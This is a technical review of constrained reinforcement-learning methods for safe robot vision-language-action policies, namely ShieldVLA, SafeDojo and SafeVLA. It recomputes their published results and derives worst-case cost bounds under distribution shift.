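In an empty hallway, the gate may differ little from SafeVLA. An action that doesn't change the expected cost has a cost advantage of zero, so the multiplier adds no penalty. The methods differ when a risky action is also useful. A large enough reward can outweigh the cost of brushing past a vase under SafeVLA, whereas the gate excludes reward for actions below the threshold and cost for actions above it.

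ShieldVLA's weight $\beta$ follows the same kind of update as SafeVLA's multiplier but stays between 0.5 and 15. The cost limits for Safety-CHORES are 2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for fetching. As in SafeVLA, these are 20% of FLaRe's cost. $\beta$ affects only the states that the critic flags, and because it never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the policy toward safety in those states after it has met the limit. The method therefore doesn't solve the CMDP that Tayal and Nambi start from.

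They don't explain how they apply the safety gradient, which needs an action that can vary continuously, to the 20 discrete actions of Safety-CHORES. They write that the critic's target at the end of an episode is the final margin, but the printed formula gives $(1-\gamma)$ times that margin, or a hundredth of it at $\gamma = 0.99$. The code may well differ from the formula, but in their robot-arm task, where touching the obstacle ends the episode, a collision would barely affect the values of a critic trained on the formula as printed.

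### Safety scores from a vision-language model

The critic needs a margin for every camera image. Tayal and Nambi get it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, using a rubric of short questions. For two driving tasks, the questions cover how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room is left to manoeuvre. Each answer is a number between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of the answers gives a severity $\rho$, which a logistic regression converts to a margin, $\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$.

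The regression learns $a$ and $b$ from images labelled by whether anything unsafe happened in their episode, so every image in an episode has the same label. The designer doesn't have to label individual steps, but a harmless image from the first second is labelled unsafe if the robot hits something a minute later.

For Safety-CHORES, the questions follow SafeVLA's five hazards. The weights run from 2 for blind spots to 5 for dangerous equipment and critical points, so this signal includes the severity scale that SafeVLA's costs lack. Some of the questions can't be answered from a single image. The blind-spot question, for example, depends on whether the robot saw an object earlier. The prompt also includes the claim that the simulator has already detected a violation, which would be untrue of most images.

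The scores do a poor job of separating unsafe images from safe ones. Tayal and Nambi measure this by AUROC, the probability that an unsafe image gets a worse score than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance. On difficult images from just before contact in TurtleBot-Nav, one of the driving tasks, the AUROC was 0.512. It rose to 0.608 after a larger model used wrongly ranked pairs of images to generate two more questions. In Safety-CHORES navigation it was 0.548, though the copied labels would give even a good scorer a low AUROC.

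A better scorer made surprisingly little difference to the policy. The two-billion-parameter scorer had an AUROC of 0.500 or 0.550 on the difficult images, depending on the rubric. With it, ShieldVLA succeeded in 56% of TurtleBot-Nav episodes at a mean cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 with the larger scorer. Either the critic learns a lot from weakly informative scores, or much of the gain doesn't depend on what the scores measure. A run with shuffled scores would help to distinguish these explanations, much as Tetteh and Fleming's fixed confidence weight did for CLIP, but Tayal and Nambi don't report one.

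### ShieldVLA's results and ablations

All five environments are simulated. In Dubins-VL, a car seen from above steers at constant speed. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball, and in Franka-Reach, an arm reaches for a target near an upright cylinder. The other two are the navigation and fetching tasks from Safety-CHORES. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean cumulative cost, over 200 episodes. VisionCBF is an earlier method from Tayal and other colleagues.

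| Environment | Reward only | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.18 / 1.31 | 0.32 / 1.3 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.24 / 1.22 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.18 / 6.34 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.8 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

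An episode counts as a success here only if it has no violations. SafeVLA's navigation score of 0.59 is therefore lower than the 0.865 that Zhang and colleagues report, because they also count successes with violations. The mean costs are close, at 1.82 here and 1.854 in their results.

ShieldVLA beats SafeVLA on both measures in every environment. The cost difference is smallest in Safety-CHORES navigation, where ShieldVLA's cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across three training runs. SafeVLA has only one reported result per environment, so its variation is unknown.

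Tayal and Nambi summarise the table as an average gain of 0.13 in success and a 57% cut in cost. The success figure is correct, but the cost figure doesn't match the table, where the five percentage reductions average about 47% and total cost falls by about 55%. The cut would be 57% if ShieldVLA's cost in Dubins-VL were zero, as they state in the text, rather than the 1.3 printed in the table. A value near zero is plausible, because in a separate Dubins-VL test the cost fell to 0.08 with the threshold $\delta$ set to 0.15 (the default is 0.2).

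In the same test, the results depended heavily on the threshold $\delta$. Increasing it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised success from 0.42 to 0.46. Further increases lowered both, and success fell to 0.37 at $\delta = 0.2$. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that where violations are rare, the critic's training data contain too few states near the edge of the safe set, and $\delta$ effectively has to be tuned by hand.

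To isolate the gate's effect, the ShieldVLA paper tests a version that keeps the critic and the rubric scores but replaces the gate with a weighted safety penalty subtracted at every state, as in a Lagrangian method. On TurtleBot-Nav, this version had a success rate of 0.33 and a cost of 7.80, compared with 0.54 and 6.90 with the gate. The paper attributes ShieldVLA's advantage to the gate, but comparison with SafeVLA (0.34 and 14.6) suggests that the gate mainly improved success. The penalty version achieved almost nine tenths of the cost reduction without raising the success rate. These results come from one environment and may differ in others.

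Another ablation replaced the rubric margin with a binary one from the simulator: 1 when safe and −5 on collision.

| Environment | Binary margin, success / cost | Rubric margin, success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.31 / 2.80 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.65 / 1.60 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.60 / 7.14 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.25 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

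Tayal and Nambi write that the binary signal makes task performance collapse in three of the four environments, but the table shows a large drop in two, a small one in navigation and a clear improvement in fetching. They attribute the drops to a gate that intervenes too early, and the choice of −5 may be partly responsible. Replacing −1 with −5 in the earlier calculation changes the value to $1 - 6\gamma^j$. With TurtleBot-Nav's $\gamma$ of 0.95, the critic would then flag states up to 34 steps before a collision instead of 13, in episodes that last at most 100 steps during training. A value closer to zero than −5 might have narrowed the gap.

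On the fetching task, the gate with a binary margin beat SafeVLA on both measures without a vision-language model, which is encouraging for designers who have a simulator with contact data. The rubric is more useful where no such data exist, but the policy's safe set is then only as good as the scorer's ratings of danger. Tayal and Nambi call all their safety claims empirical for this reason. They also report that their method's results worsened less than SafeVLA's when colours and lighting changed.

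### Practising in imagined video

With ShieldVLA, the policy still commits violations in a simulator. *SafeDojo* instead trains the policy in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after a given sequence of actions. It adapts Wan 2.2, a general video generator, using recorded trajectories from SafeLIBERO, the tabletop tasks with added obstacles used to test AEGIS. The data consists of 1,500 simulated trajectories for each of the four task suites, half of them with collisions.

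Training starts from a single image and an instruction. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, outputs eight small arm movements, and the world model generates the eight frames that would follow. The policy then outputs eight more movements based on the generated scene, and the cycle repeats for up to 240 steps, or 512 in the suite of two-stage tasks. Each starting image yields 16 such trajectories.

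Two small networks replace the simulator's reward and cost. A success classifier estimates from each imagined frame whether the task is complete. A contact predictor takes the world model's internal representation of the current scene and the next eight proposed movements, and outputs the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. It doesn't use the frames generated for those movements, so errors in them can't affect its estimates. On one task, adding the predicted future to its input raised safe success from 48% to 50% but lowered task success from 60% to 58%.

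The reward of a trajectory is the average success score over all steps. Its cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities, and the constraint keeps the mean cost at or below 0.2. *SafeDojo* states the problem as a CMDP with a limit on discounted cumulative cost and describes the top-16 average as a surrogate.

Under the surrogate, a trajectory with three certain contacts and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the limit. A trajectory with 16 contacts has a cost of 1, and so does one with 200. A robot stuck against an obstacle therefore incurs no further cost by pushing on after the 16th contact, whereas SafeVLA's cumulative cost would keep rising. The advantage of the surrogate is that a short, dangerous moment isn't averaged away over a long, mostly harmless episode.

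### Constrained GRPO

*SafeDojo* optimises the policy with a constrained form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is often used to fine-tune language models. PPO uses a critic to judge whether an action did better than expected, while GRPO compares whole trajectories from the same starting point. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each trajectory's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every action in the trajectory. This avoids training a critic but assigns credit less precisely, because a late collision counts as much against the sensible movements before it as against the movement that caused it.

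Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added costs and Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. The obvious way to do this is to subtract the weighted cost from the reward and then standardise the total. But the weight then depends on how much reward and cost happen to vary within the group. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, costs have one of 0.5, and the multiplier is 0.2. The weighted costs then vary as much as the rewards, so cost has the same influence as reward, not a fifth of it. Girgis and colleagues standardise reward and cost separately and then combine them. In *SafeDojo*'s version, with $\eta$ as the multiplier, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

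$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}.$$

The multiplier follows the plain update rule with a step size of 0.05 and can't go below zero.

Girgis and colleagues tested GRPO on a driving benchmark whose overall score runs from 0 to 1. In ordinary scenes, it scored 0.774 with separate standardisation and 0.743 with the combined form. In harder scenes that required corrections, the scores were 0.516 and 0.436. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier scored lower than both versions in ordinary scenes (0.737) but higher than both in the harder scenes (0.536).

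Separate standardisation also discards the size of the costs. If all 16 trajectories are nearly harmless, with contact costs between 0.001 and 0.002, dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces a safety signal as strong as one from a group where half the trajectories crash. The weight of cost relative to reward therefore varies from one starting scene to the next, while a CMDP's multiplier applies the same weight to all of them. Girgis and colleagues accept that their update no longer preserves the original Lagrangian objective in order to make training steadier.

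### SafeDojo's simulation results

SafeLIBERO has 16 tasks at each of two levels. Level I places an obstacle near the target object, and Level II places it further away but in the arm's path. All the methods, including a version of SafeVLA that *SafeDojo* built for this robot arm, start from the same policy and train on Level I only. PPO trains for task reward alone in the simulator, while WMPO and WoVR do so in a world model. The figures are percentages of episodes, and the collision-free columns average the published results for individual tasks.

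| Method | Level I: success | Safe success | Collision-free | Level II: success | Safe success | Collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation only | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 70.6 |
| AEGIS | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 88.5 |
| PPO | 54.1 | 39.9 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 43.3 | 70.4 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 75.9 |
| WMPO | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 68.3 |
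| WoVR | 50.6 | 37.6 | 59.5 | 50.1 | 44.0 | 74.3 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 73.8 |

SafeDojo's safe success rate on Level I was 8.25 points higher than SafeVLA's, mostly because it completed more tasks. Its share of collision-free episodes was only 1.5 points higher, though its contacts were shorter, averaging 10.6 steps per episode instead of 16.1. The comparison with WMPO is better evidence for the safety part of the method. Both train in a world model, but only SafeDojo adds the cost, and its share of collision-free episodes was 8 points higher with no loss of success.

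The two constrained methods, SafeDojo and SafeVLA, perform about equally on Level II. The rounding of the published percentages suggests 50 episodes per task. If so, SafeDojo had one more safe success than SafeVLA out of 800 episodes. SafeVLA had slightly more collision-free episodes.

SafeDojo also had a separate policy checkpoint for each task, as did WMPO, while WoVR had one for each suite of four tasks. SafeVLA probably had one per suite too, since the paper refers to its "Spatial checkpoint", and Spatial is one of the suites. Having to learn four tasks with one network could account for some of the difference in task success.

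The saving in collisions is clearer. That SafeVLA checkpoint went through 4,282 unsafe trajectories in training, while SafeDojo needed 750 recorded ones for the whole suite. However, avoiding simulated collisions brings little benefit, and SafeDojo needs a 14-billion-parameter video model and 32 GPUs for policy training. Its approach makes more sense where no good simulator exists, but someone would then have to collect the 750 collisions another way. In *SafeDojo*'s trials on physical arms, the method had the highest safe success rate, but it still relied on simulated collisions.

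The constraint didn't remove the need to choose a weight either. On one Level I task, a starting multiplier of 0.1 gave 38% safe success, 0.2 gave 58%, 0.3 gave 48% and 0.6 gave 26%. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a multiplier that starts at 0.6 is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates. *SafeDojo* criticises fixed penalties for their sensitivity to a hand-chosen weight, but its own results depend heavily on a hand-chosen starting value. Replacing the adaptive multiplier with a fixed 0.3 on the same task lowered safe success only from 48% to 46% and raised task success from 60% to 68%.

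On held-out imagined trajectories, the contact predictor had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97, far above ShieldVLA's rubric scores, but it had the advantage of training on the simulator's contact labels. It was least accurate on the suite of two-stage tasks, where the world model predicts from its own output up to 64 times in a row. On that suite at Level I, SafeDojo finished with 34% safe success, the same as the policy it started from.

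Meeting the cost limit in the world model's predictions is also weak evidence that a policy will avoid real contacts. The selected policy had a mean predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, but it touched the obstacle in 28% of episodes when run in the simulator on the task used for the multiplier sweep.

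## Checking SafeVLA's reported safety gains

ShieldVLA and SafeDojo both treat SafeVLA as the method to outperform. SafeVLA's standing rests mainly on Zhang and colleagues' report that it reduced safety cost by 83.58% and raised the success rate by 3.85% compared with FLaRe. Both figures can be calculated from the paper's main table, but the reduction in safety cost depends more on the choice of cost limit than on the training method.

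### What the tests compared

The tests cover 543 tasks in unseen houses. SafeVLA, FLaRe and the version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty on violations all start from SPOC-DINOv2, a version of SPOC that uses the DINOv2 image encoder. Zhang and colleagues class the two FLaRe models as fair comparisons because they share this starting point and trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA.

The other baselines differ from SafeVLA in more than their safety training. Some are SPOC policies trained without reinforcement learning, one of them on a larger set of demonstrations. Poliformer learned by reinforcement learning from scratch and can only navigate. Two other SPOC policies receive privileged information, a box drawn around the target object in the camera image. In object navigation, the box raised the success rate of the SPOC policy with more demonstrations from 0.38 to 0.849. The policy's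 cost hardly changed, from 17.594 to 17.497, so knowing where the target is evidently doesn't stop a robot from hitting things on the way.

The table gives the results for SafeVLA and the two fair baselines.

| Task | FLaRe, success | SafeVLA, success | FLaRe, cost | FLaRe with penalty, cost | SafeVLA, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object navigation | 0.822 | 0.865 | 12.356 | 4.755 | 1.854 |
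| Picking up | 0.91 | 0.928 | 7.076 | 7.496 | 0.372 |
| Fetching | 0.605 | 0.637 | 43.364 | 18.2 | 8.084 |
| Mean success, total cost | 0.78 | 0.81 | 62.796 | 30.5 | 10.310 |

### Recomputing the headline

The 83.58% reduction is the fall in total cost across three tasks, from 62.796 for FLaRe to 10.310 for SafeVLA. The project page calls it an average, but the reductions on the three tasks are 85.0%, 94.7% and 81.4%, which average 87.0%. Adding the costs first gives more weight to the tasks with high costs. Fetching makes up 69% of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines the 83.58% figure.

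The 3.85% is a relative increase in the mean success rate, from 0.78 to 0.81. In absolute terms, SafeVLA completed about three more tasks per hundred.

The safety figure is hard to interpret without the cost limit, which was 20% of FLaRe's cost. Any policy that just met that limit would show a reduction of about 80%, however it was trained. A limit of 10% would have produced a reduction nearer 90%, provided that training met it. SafeVLA's total cost is 18% lower than a fifth of FLaRe's, so it did somewhat better than the limit required.

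The limit doesn't guarantee that the robot still does its job, so the more important result is that success didn't fall. If the test episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in mean success runs from a loss of about 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.6. The tests therefore make a large loss unlikely, but they are only weak evidence of a gain. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

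Comparing SafeVLA with the penalised version of FLaRe better shows what constrained training adds, because both methods learn from the cost signal. SafeVLA's total cost was 66% lower, and it completed more object navigation and fetching tasks, though a better-chosen penalty might have narrowed both gaps.

### Where the reduction came from

In the breakdown by hazard, corners account for 71% of the fall in total cost from FLaRe to SafeVLA, and blind spots for 26%. Almost all of SafeVLA's measured gain therefore comes from the robot getting stuck less and bumping into things less.

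Training for reward alone had done little to fix either problem. The corner cost was 7.451 for SPOC-DINOv2 and 7.790 for FLaRe, even though fine-tuning had raised the success rate in object navigation from 0.43 to 0.822. The task reward depends only on whether the robot succeeds, so a robot that scrapes along a wall before finding the bed still earns the full reward.

The kind of violation also helps explain why the limit reduced success so little. A robot jammed against a wardrobe accumulates cost while using up its 600 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that FLaRe's high-cost episodes were more often failures, and a policy that learns to avoid jams should incur less cost and succeed more often. A limit on a hazard that the robot can avoid only by giving up the task would probably reduce success more.

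The totals in the breakdown match those for object navigation, where the arm has little to do. There is no such breakdown for fetching, which contributes most to the headline result and requires the robot to reach among other objects. SafeVLA could have reduced the safety cost of fetching mostly by driving better, with little change in how it handles objects on the table.

### Discrepancies in the published figures

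The main table gives one number per cell, with no intervals and no count of training runs. Some of the success rates don't fit the stated number of tasks. With 200 object-navigation tasks, the success rate could be 0.820 or 0.825, but not the 0.822 reported for FLaRe. SafeVLA's rates of 0.928 on 171 tasks and 0.637 on 172 tasks are impossible for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues may have averaged several test runs, or a few tasks may have failed to load.

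SafeVLA's cost in object navigation appears as 1.854, 1.770 and 1.920 in different tables, and FLaRe's as 12.356, 12.010 and 13.020. For each policy, the highest figure is about 8% above the lowest. If these are repeated tests of the same policies, that variation is too small to explain the gap between SafeVLA and FLaRe.

The cost for fetching is a bigger problem, because its two published values, 8.084 and 8.984, lie on either side of the implied limit. A one-digit error would explain the difference, but both values went into further calculations. The headline figure of 83.58% requires 8.084, while the average change in the table of tests under changed lighting and colours requires 8.984. With 8.984, the headline figure would be 82.1%.

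The difference of 0.9 may also be real variation between tests. Over 172 episodes it adds up to a cost of about 155, which one robot stuck for 155 steps could produce. A single bad episode may therefore determine whether SafeVLA satisfies its constraint in fetching.

The headline figures also predate the cost functions described in the final paper. The early version already reported 83.58% and 3.85%, but it had two cost functions instead of five safety rules. One covered the robot's own safety, and the other covered objects, with a cost of 1 if the robot displaced one object and 2 if it displaced two or more. Since the figures are identical to two decimal places, the main table probably contains the original measurements. The hazard breakdown uses the five rules and has similar totals, so the change of definition seems to matter little in object navigation. There is no such check for the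 other two tasks.

### The worst episodes

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10, and that the cost of its worst episode was 1/35 that of FLaRe's worst. They say this holds across all test trajectories and don't name a task.

The claim can't be true of fetching. When Tayal and Nambi tested SafeVLA on that task, it succeeded without any violation in 34% of episodes. If the remaining episodes each had a cost of 10, the mean would be 6.6, which is below both published values. The claim must therefore refer to object navigation or picking up, where SafeVLA's mean costs of 1.854 and 0.372 are low enough to be consistent with it.

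The factor of 35 compares only the worst episode from each policy. If SafeVLA's worst episode had a cost of 10, FLaRe's had a cost of 350, equivalent to a robot being stuck for more than half of the 600-step maximum. In that case, a single SafeVLA episode with a cost of 100 would have reduced the factor to 3.5.

The absence of episodes with a cost above 10 is more informative. The limit on mean cost left room for many such episodes, so SafeVLA did much better than its constraint required. But 200 episodes without one are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that does twenty jobs a day would have one every three or four days on average.

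### Does safety depend on success?

Zhang and colleagues claim on the project page that SafeVLA's safety is independent of task success and that the robot "fails safely". Part of their evidence is the correlation between an episode's cost and its success, which was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for SafeVLA. The p-value for SafeVLA's correlation was 0.0136, above their threshold of 0.01, so they accept the hypothesis of no correlation and describe safety as largely decoupled from success.

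With the more common threshold of 0.05, the same data would lead to the opposite conclusion. Missing a significance threshold also doesn't establish that a correlation is zero. The published values imply about 189 episodes, which matches none of the three tasks. With that many episodes, the 95% interval for SafeVLA's correlation runs from about −0.31 to −0.04, so its episodes with higher safety costs probably do fail more often.

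The correlation appears weaker than FLaRe's, but a test of the difference, treating the two sets of episodes as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is also above the 0.01 threshold. SafeVLA's costs also vary less, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. It would be reasonable to describe the costs as less dependent on success, but not as independent of it.

### Later measurements by other groups

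The closest thing to a replication comes from Tayal and Nambi, who used SafeVLA as a baseline for ShieldVLA. The table compares mean costs.

| Policy and task | Zhang and colleagues | Tayal and Nambi |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, object navigation | 1.854 | 1.82 |
| SafeVLA, fetching | 8.084 or 8.984 | 8.98 |
| Reward only, object navigation | 12.356 | 13.2 |
| Reward only, fetching | 43.364 | 14.1 |

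Tayal and Nambi's figures for SafeVLA are close to the original ones, probably because they tested the published SafeVLA policy again. Two details suggest that they did not copy the figures. They report how often SafeVLA succeeded without a violation, which requires records of individual episodes, and their costs under changed colours and lighting differ from the original ones by up to about 10%. They also write that all methods trained for the same number of steps, which suggests that they retrained SafeVLA. However, two separate training runs would rarely agree this closely, and ShieldVLA's own fetching cost had a standard deviation of 0.58 across three runs. Testing the published policy again would confirm the measurements but not show that the training procedure reliably produces such a policy.

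The original paper does not report these violation-free success rates. If both groups tested the same policy, about a third of its successful navigation episodes and nearly half of its successful fetches included at least one violation.

The reward-only costs agree in navigation but differ by a factor of three in fetching. The task-optimised checkpoint that Nguyen and colleagues ran was also near the lower figure, at 15.05. Neither of these policies is necessarily FLaRe, and the checkpoint completed fewer tasks than FLaRe did. Still, the discrepancy matters because SafeVLA's reported reduction depends heavily on FLaRe's fetching cost. If that cost were 14.1, the total reduction would be 69% instead of 83.58%. The 20% rule would also have set the fetching limit at 2.8, about a third of the cost SafeVLA reached.

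A few extreme episodes could account for much of FLaRe's mean cost of 43.364 in fetching. One episode in which the robot is stuck for 600 steps adds 3.5 to the mean over 172 episodes, so a dozen such episodes would account for nearly all of it. Publishing FLaRe's cost for each fetching episode would help more than any other single check. No independent group appears to have retrained both FLaRe and SafeVLA on Safety-CHORES and published the results.

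Peer review and the public code don't fill this gap. Reviewers for a conference such as NeurIPS don't normally rerun experiments of this size. The code was public from the start. A catalogue entry from May 2025 lists three open issues, one copy made by another user and no changes since 18 March, but it is too early to show whether others later reproduced the training.

Another obstacle is that SafeVLA's cost is defined only in one simulator. *SafeVLA-Bench* describes it as defined only for Safety-CHORES, which is slightly too strong, because Zhang and colleagues also applied their detectors to other collections of simulated homes in the same simulator. Anyone who tests the method on a different robot needs a new cost function, so the results are better evidence about constrained training in general than about the original numbers.

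Those results are mixed. Tayal and Nambi list cost limits of 3 for Dubins-VL, 3 for TurtleBot-Nav and 2 for Franka-Reach. If SafeVLA trained with the same limits, it stayed within them only in Dubins-VL and far exceeded them in the other two environments. The limits may have been too tight, since ShieldVLA also exceeded them in those two environments. Tayal and Nambi also had less reason to tune SafeVLA than their own method.

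On the Level I tabletop tasks in *SafeDojo*, the rebuilt SafeVLA had about a quarter fewer episodes with a collision than reward-only PPO. The 83.58% figure is a reduction in total cost, so a policy that mainly shortened its collisions would improve much more on that measure than on the number of episodes with any contact.

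## Testing the policy under conditions that differ from training

SafeVLA's main tests use houses the policy has never visited, but the same program generated both these and the training houses, and the images, instructions, physics and safety rules are of the same kind. The cost limit applies to the average safety cost, and only under such conditions. The Lagrange multiplier and the policy stop changing when training ends, so if the robot moves to a home with dark floors and its safety cost doubles, the method does not correct for the increase.

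### Five kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment. Shifts can be sorted by which part of the CMDP changes, because each part can change while the others stay the same.

| What changes | Part of the problem | Example | SafeVLA's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | What the policy observes | Red walls, dim lamps | Colour, lighting, materials, flipped and noisy images |
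| Instructions | The instruction set $\mathcal{L}$ | "Couch" instead of "sofa" | Synonyms, new sentence structure, new order, garbled text |
| Scenes | The starting states $\mu$ | A hospital instead of a house | New scene types, impossible tasks |
| Physics | The transitions $\mathbb{P}$ | Wheels that slip | None |
| Safety rules | The costs $c_i$ | A ban on blocking doorways | Five new predicates |

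These shifts raise the cost in different ways. A new rule changes how the robot's behaviour is scored, but not the behaviour itself. If 5% of homes are of an unfamiliar kind, they get 5% of the weight in the average cost, however badly the robot behaves in them. A change in physics or images affects every step, so one small error can put the robot in a situation where it makes more errors.

### A worst-case bound for changed dynamics

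Suppose the physics changes from $P$ in training to $P'$ in deployment, while the policy and the costs stay the same. For each state and action, the total variation distance between $P$ and $P'$ is the share of the next state's probability that moves to other states. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the new physics changes the outcome of at most one step in a thousand on average. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest possible cost of one step.

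Write $V(s)$ for the expected discounted cost from state $s$ under the training physics and $V'(s)$ for the same under the new physics. Both include the same immediate cost, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$V'(s) - V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V'(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]\big).$$

Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V(s')]$ splits the difference into two parts:

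$$V'(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V'(s') - V(s')] + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]\big).$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest increase over all states. The first part is then at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the second part, only a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability has moved, and $V$ always lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together they give $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

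$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because an error can happen at any step, and the other because its consequences can last for the rest of the episode.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 9.9. A policy that exactly met a discounted limit of 2.32 in training could therefore have a cost of up to 12.2 after a change that affects one step in a thousand. The bound for SafeVLA would be looser, because a single step can break several rules and have a cost above 1.

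This result is a form of the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derived a version that gives 9.0 for the same numbers, and they used a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound can hold in general. In a household-robot version of that example, the robot drives around in training without touching anything. In deployment, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting jammed at each step, and it then stays jammed and incurs a cost at every step. Over a 600-step episode, its expected undiscounted cost rises from zero in training to about 149 in deployment.

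Because the bound is tight, better mathematics alone can't ensure that the constraint holds. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how the simulator is learned.

Nearly the same bound covers changed images. If new wall colours make the policy choose a different action in one step in a thousand, the extra cost is at most 10. This is slightly more than 9.9 because a different action can also change the cost of the current step. Errors in the cost function matter less because they don't change which states the robot visits, so they are multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ only once. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about rewards, and it holds for costs too.

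### Why the increase is usually smaller

The bound assumes that every unexpected outcome takes the robot from a state with no future cost to one with a cost at every step. Most unexpected outcomes are milder. For example, a robot that drifts towards a chair gets a new image at the next step and can steer away. If an unexpected outcome adds 2 to the future cost instead of 100, a shift of 0.001 adds only about 0.2 to the total. Some unexpected outcomes lower the cost, such as when a slipping wheel carries the robot away from a table.

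The bound also uses the largest shift at any state, including states that the robot never enters. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound that averages the mismatch over the states the policy visits in simulation:

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{visited}}[W].$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, which accounts for both how much probability has to move and how far. $L$ is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change between nearby states.

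The choice of distance matters a lot for robots. Suppose a command to drive 20 cm moves the simulated robot exactly 20 cm and the real one 19.9 cm. The simulated and real next states differ at every step, so the total variation distance is 1 and the earlier bound is useless. The Wasserstein distance is only 1 mm. If moving the robot by a metre could change its future cost by at most 10, a 1 mm error at every step would add at most 0.99 to the total cost.

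This bound has a weakness, because $L$ is a single number for all states. At the edge of a table, a shift of one millimetre can make a glass fall, and one such place makes $L$ very large. Small physical errors are mostly harmless in open space but not around precariously placed objects. SafeVLA's critical-point rule was meant to cover these situations.

### Changed colours, lighting and materials

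Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA in four conditions, randomising the colours of floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings in the first, the brightness and hue of the lights in the second, the materials of objects in the third, and all of these in the fourth. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean cumulative cost.

| Condition | Object navigation | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
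| Unchanged | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.984 |
| Colour | 0.804 / 3.095 | 0.902 / 1.816 | 0.602 / 15.337 |
| Lighting | 0.833 / 2.490 | 0.928 / 0.687 | 0.605 / 8.516 |
| Materials | 0.839 / 2.983 | 0.916 / 0.638 | 0.653 / 8.244 |
| All together | 0.817 / 3.212 | 0.903 / 0.406 | 0.589 / 12.496 |
| Cost limit | 2.32 | about 1.4 | about 8.7 |

In object navigation, the cost exceeds the designer's limit in all four conditions. Across the three tasks, it exceeds the limit in seven of the twelve combinations of task and condition. The success rate falls by only about four percentage points on average in navigation, and by less in the other tasks.

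Zhang and colleagues describe SafeVLA's costs under the visual changes as contained and highly stable, and say they stay well below the baselines' costs in normal conditions. This is true of FLaRe, whose navigation cost in normal conditions was 12.356, about four times SafeVLA's worst navigation result under the changes. But they report no figures for FLaRe under the same changes, so the table doesn't show whether constrained training makes a policy less sensitive to them. They also cite picking up with all changes together as a case where the cost fell, but the table shows a slight rise, from 0.372 to 0.406. The only falls are in fetching, under changed lighting and materials. Even these would be rises if the fetching cost in normal conditions were 8.084, the other value they published.

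A few bad episodes may explain some of the larger numbers. In the pickup task, the rise in cost under colour changes totals about 247 over 171 episodes, as much as one robot stuck for 247 steps. The combined condition also changes the colours, yet it raised the cost by only 0.034. The rise in cost for navigation is more credible because it appears in every condition.
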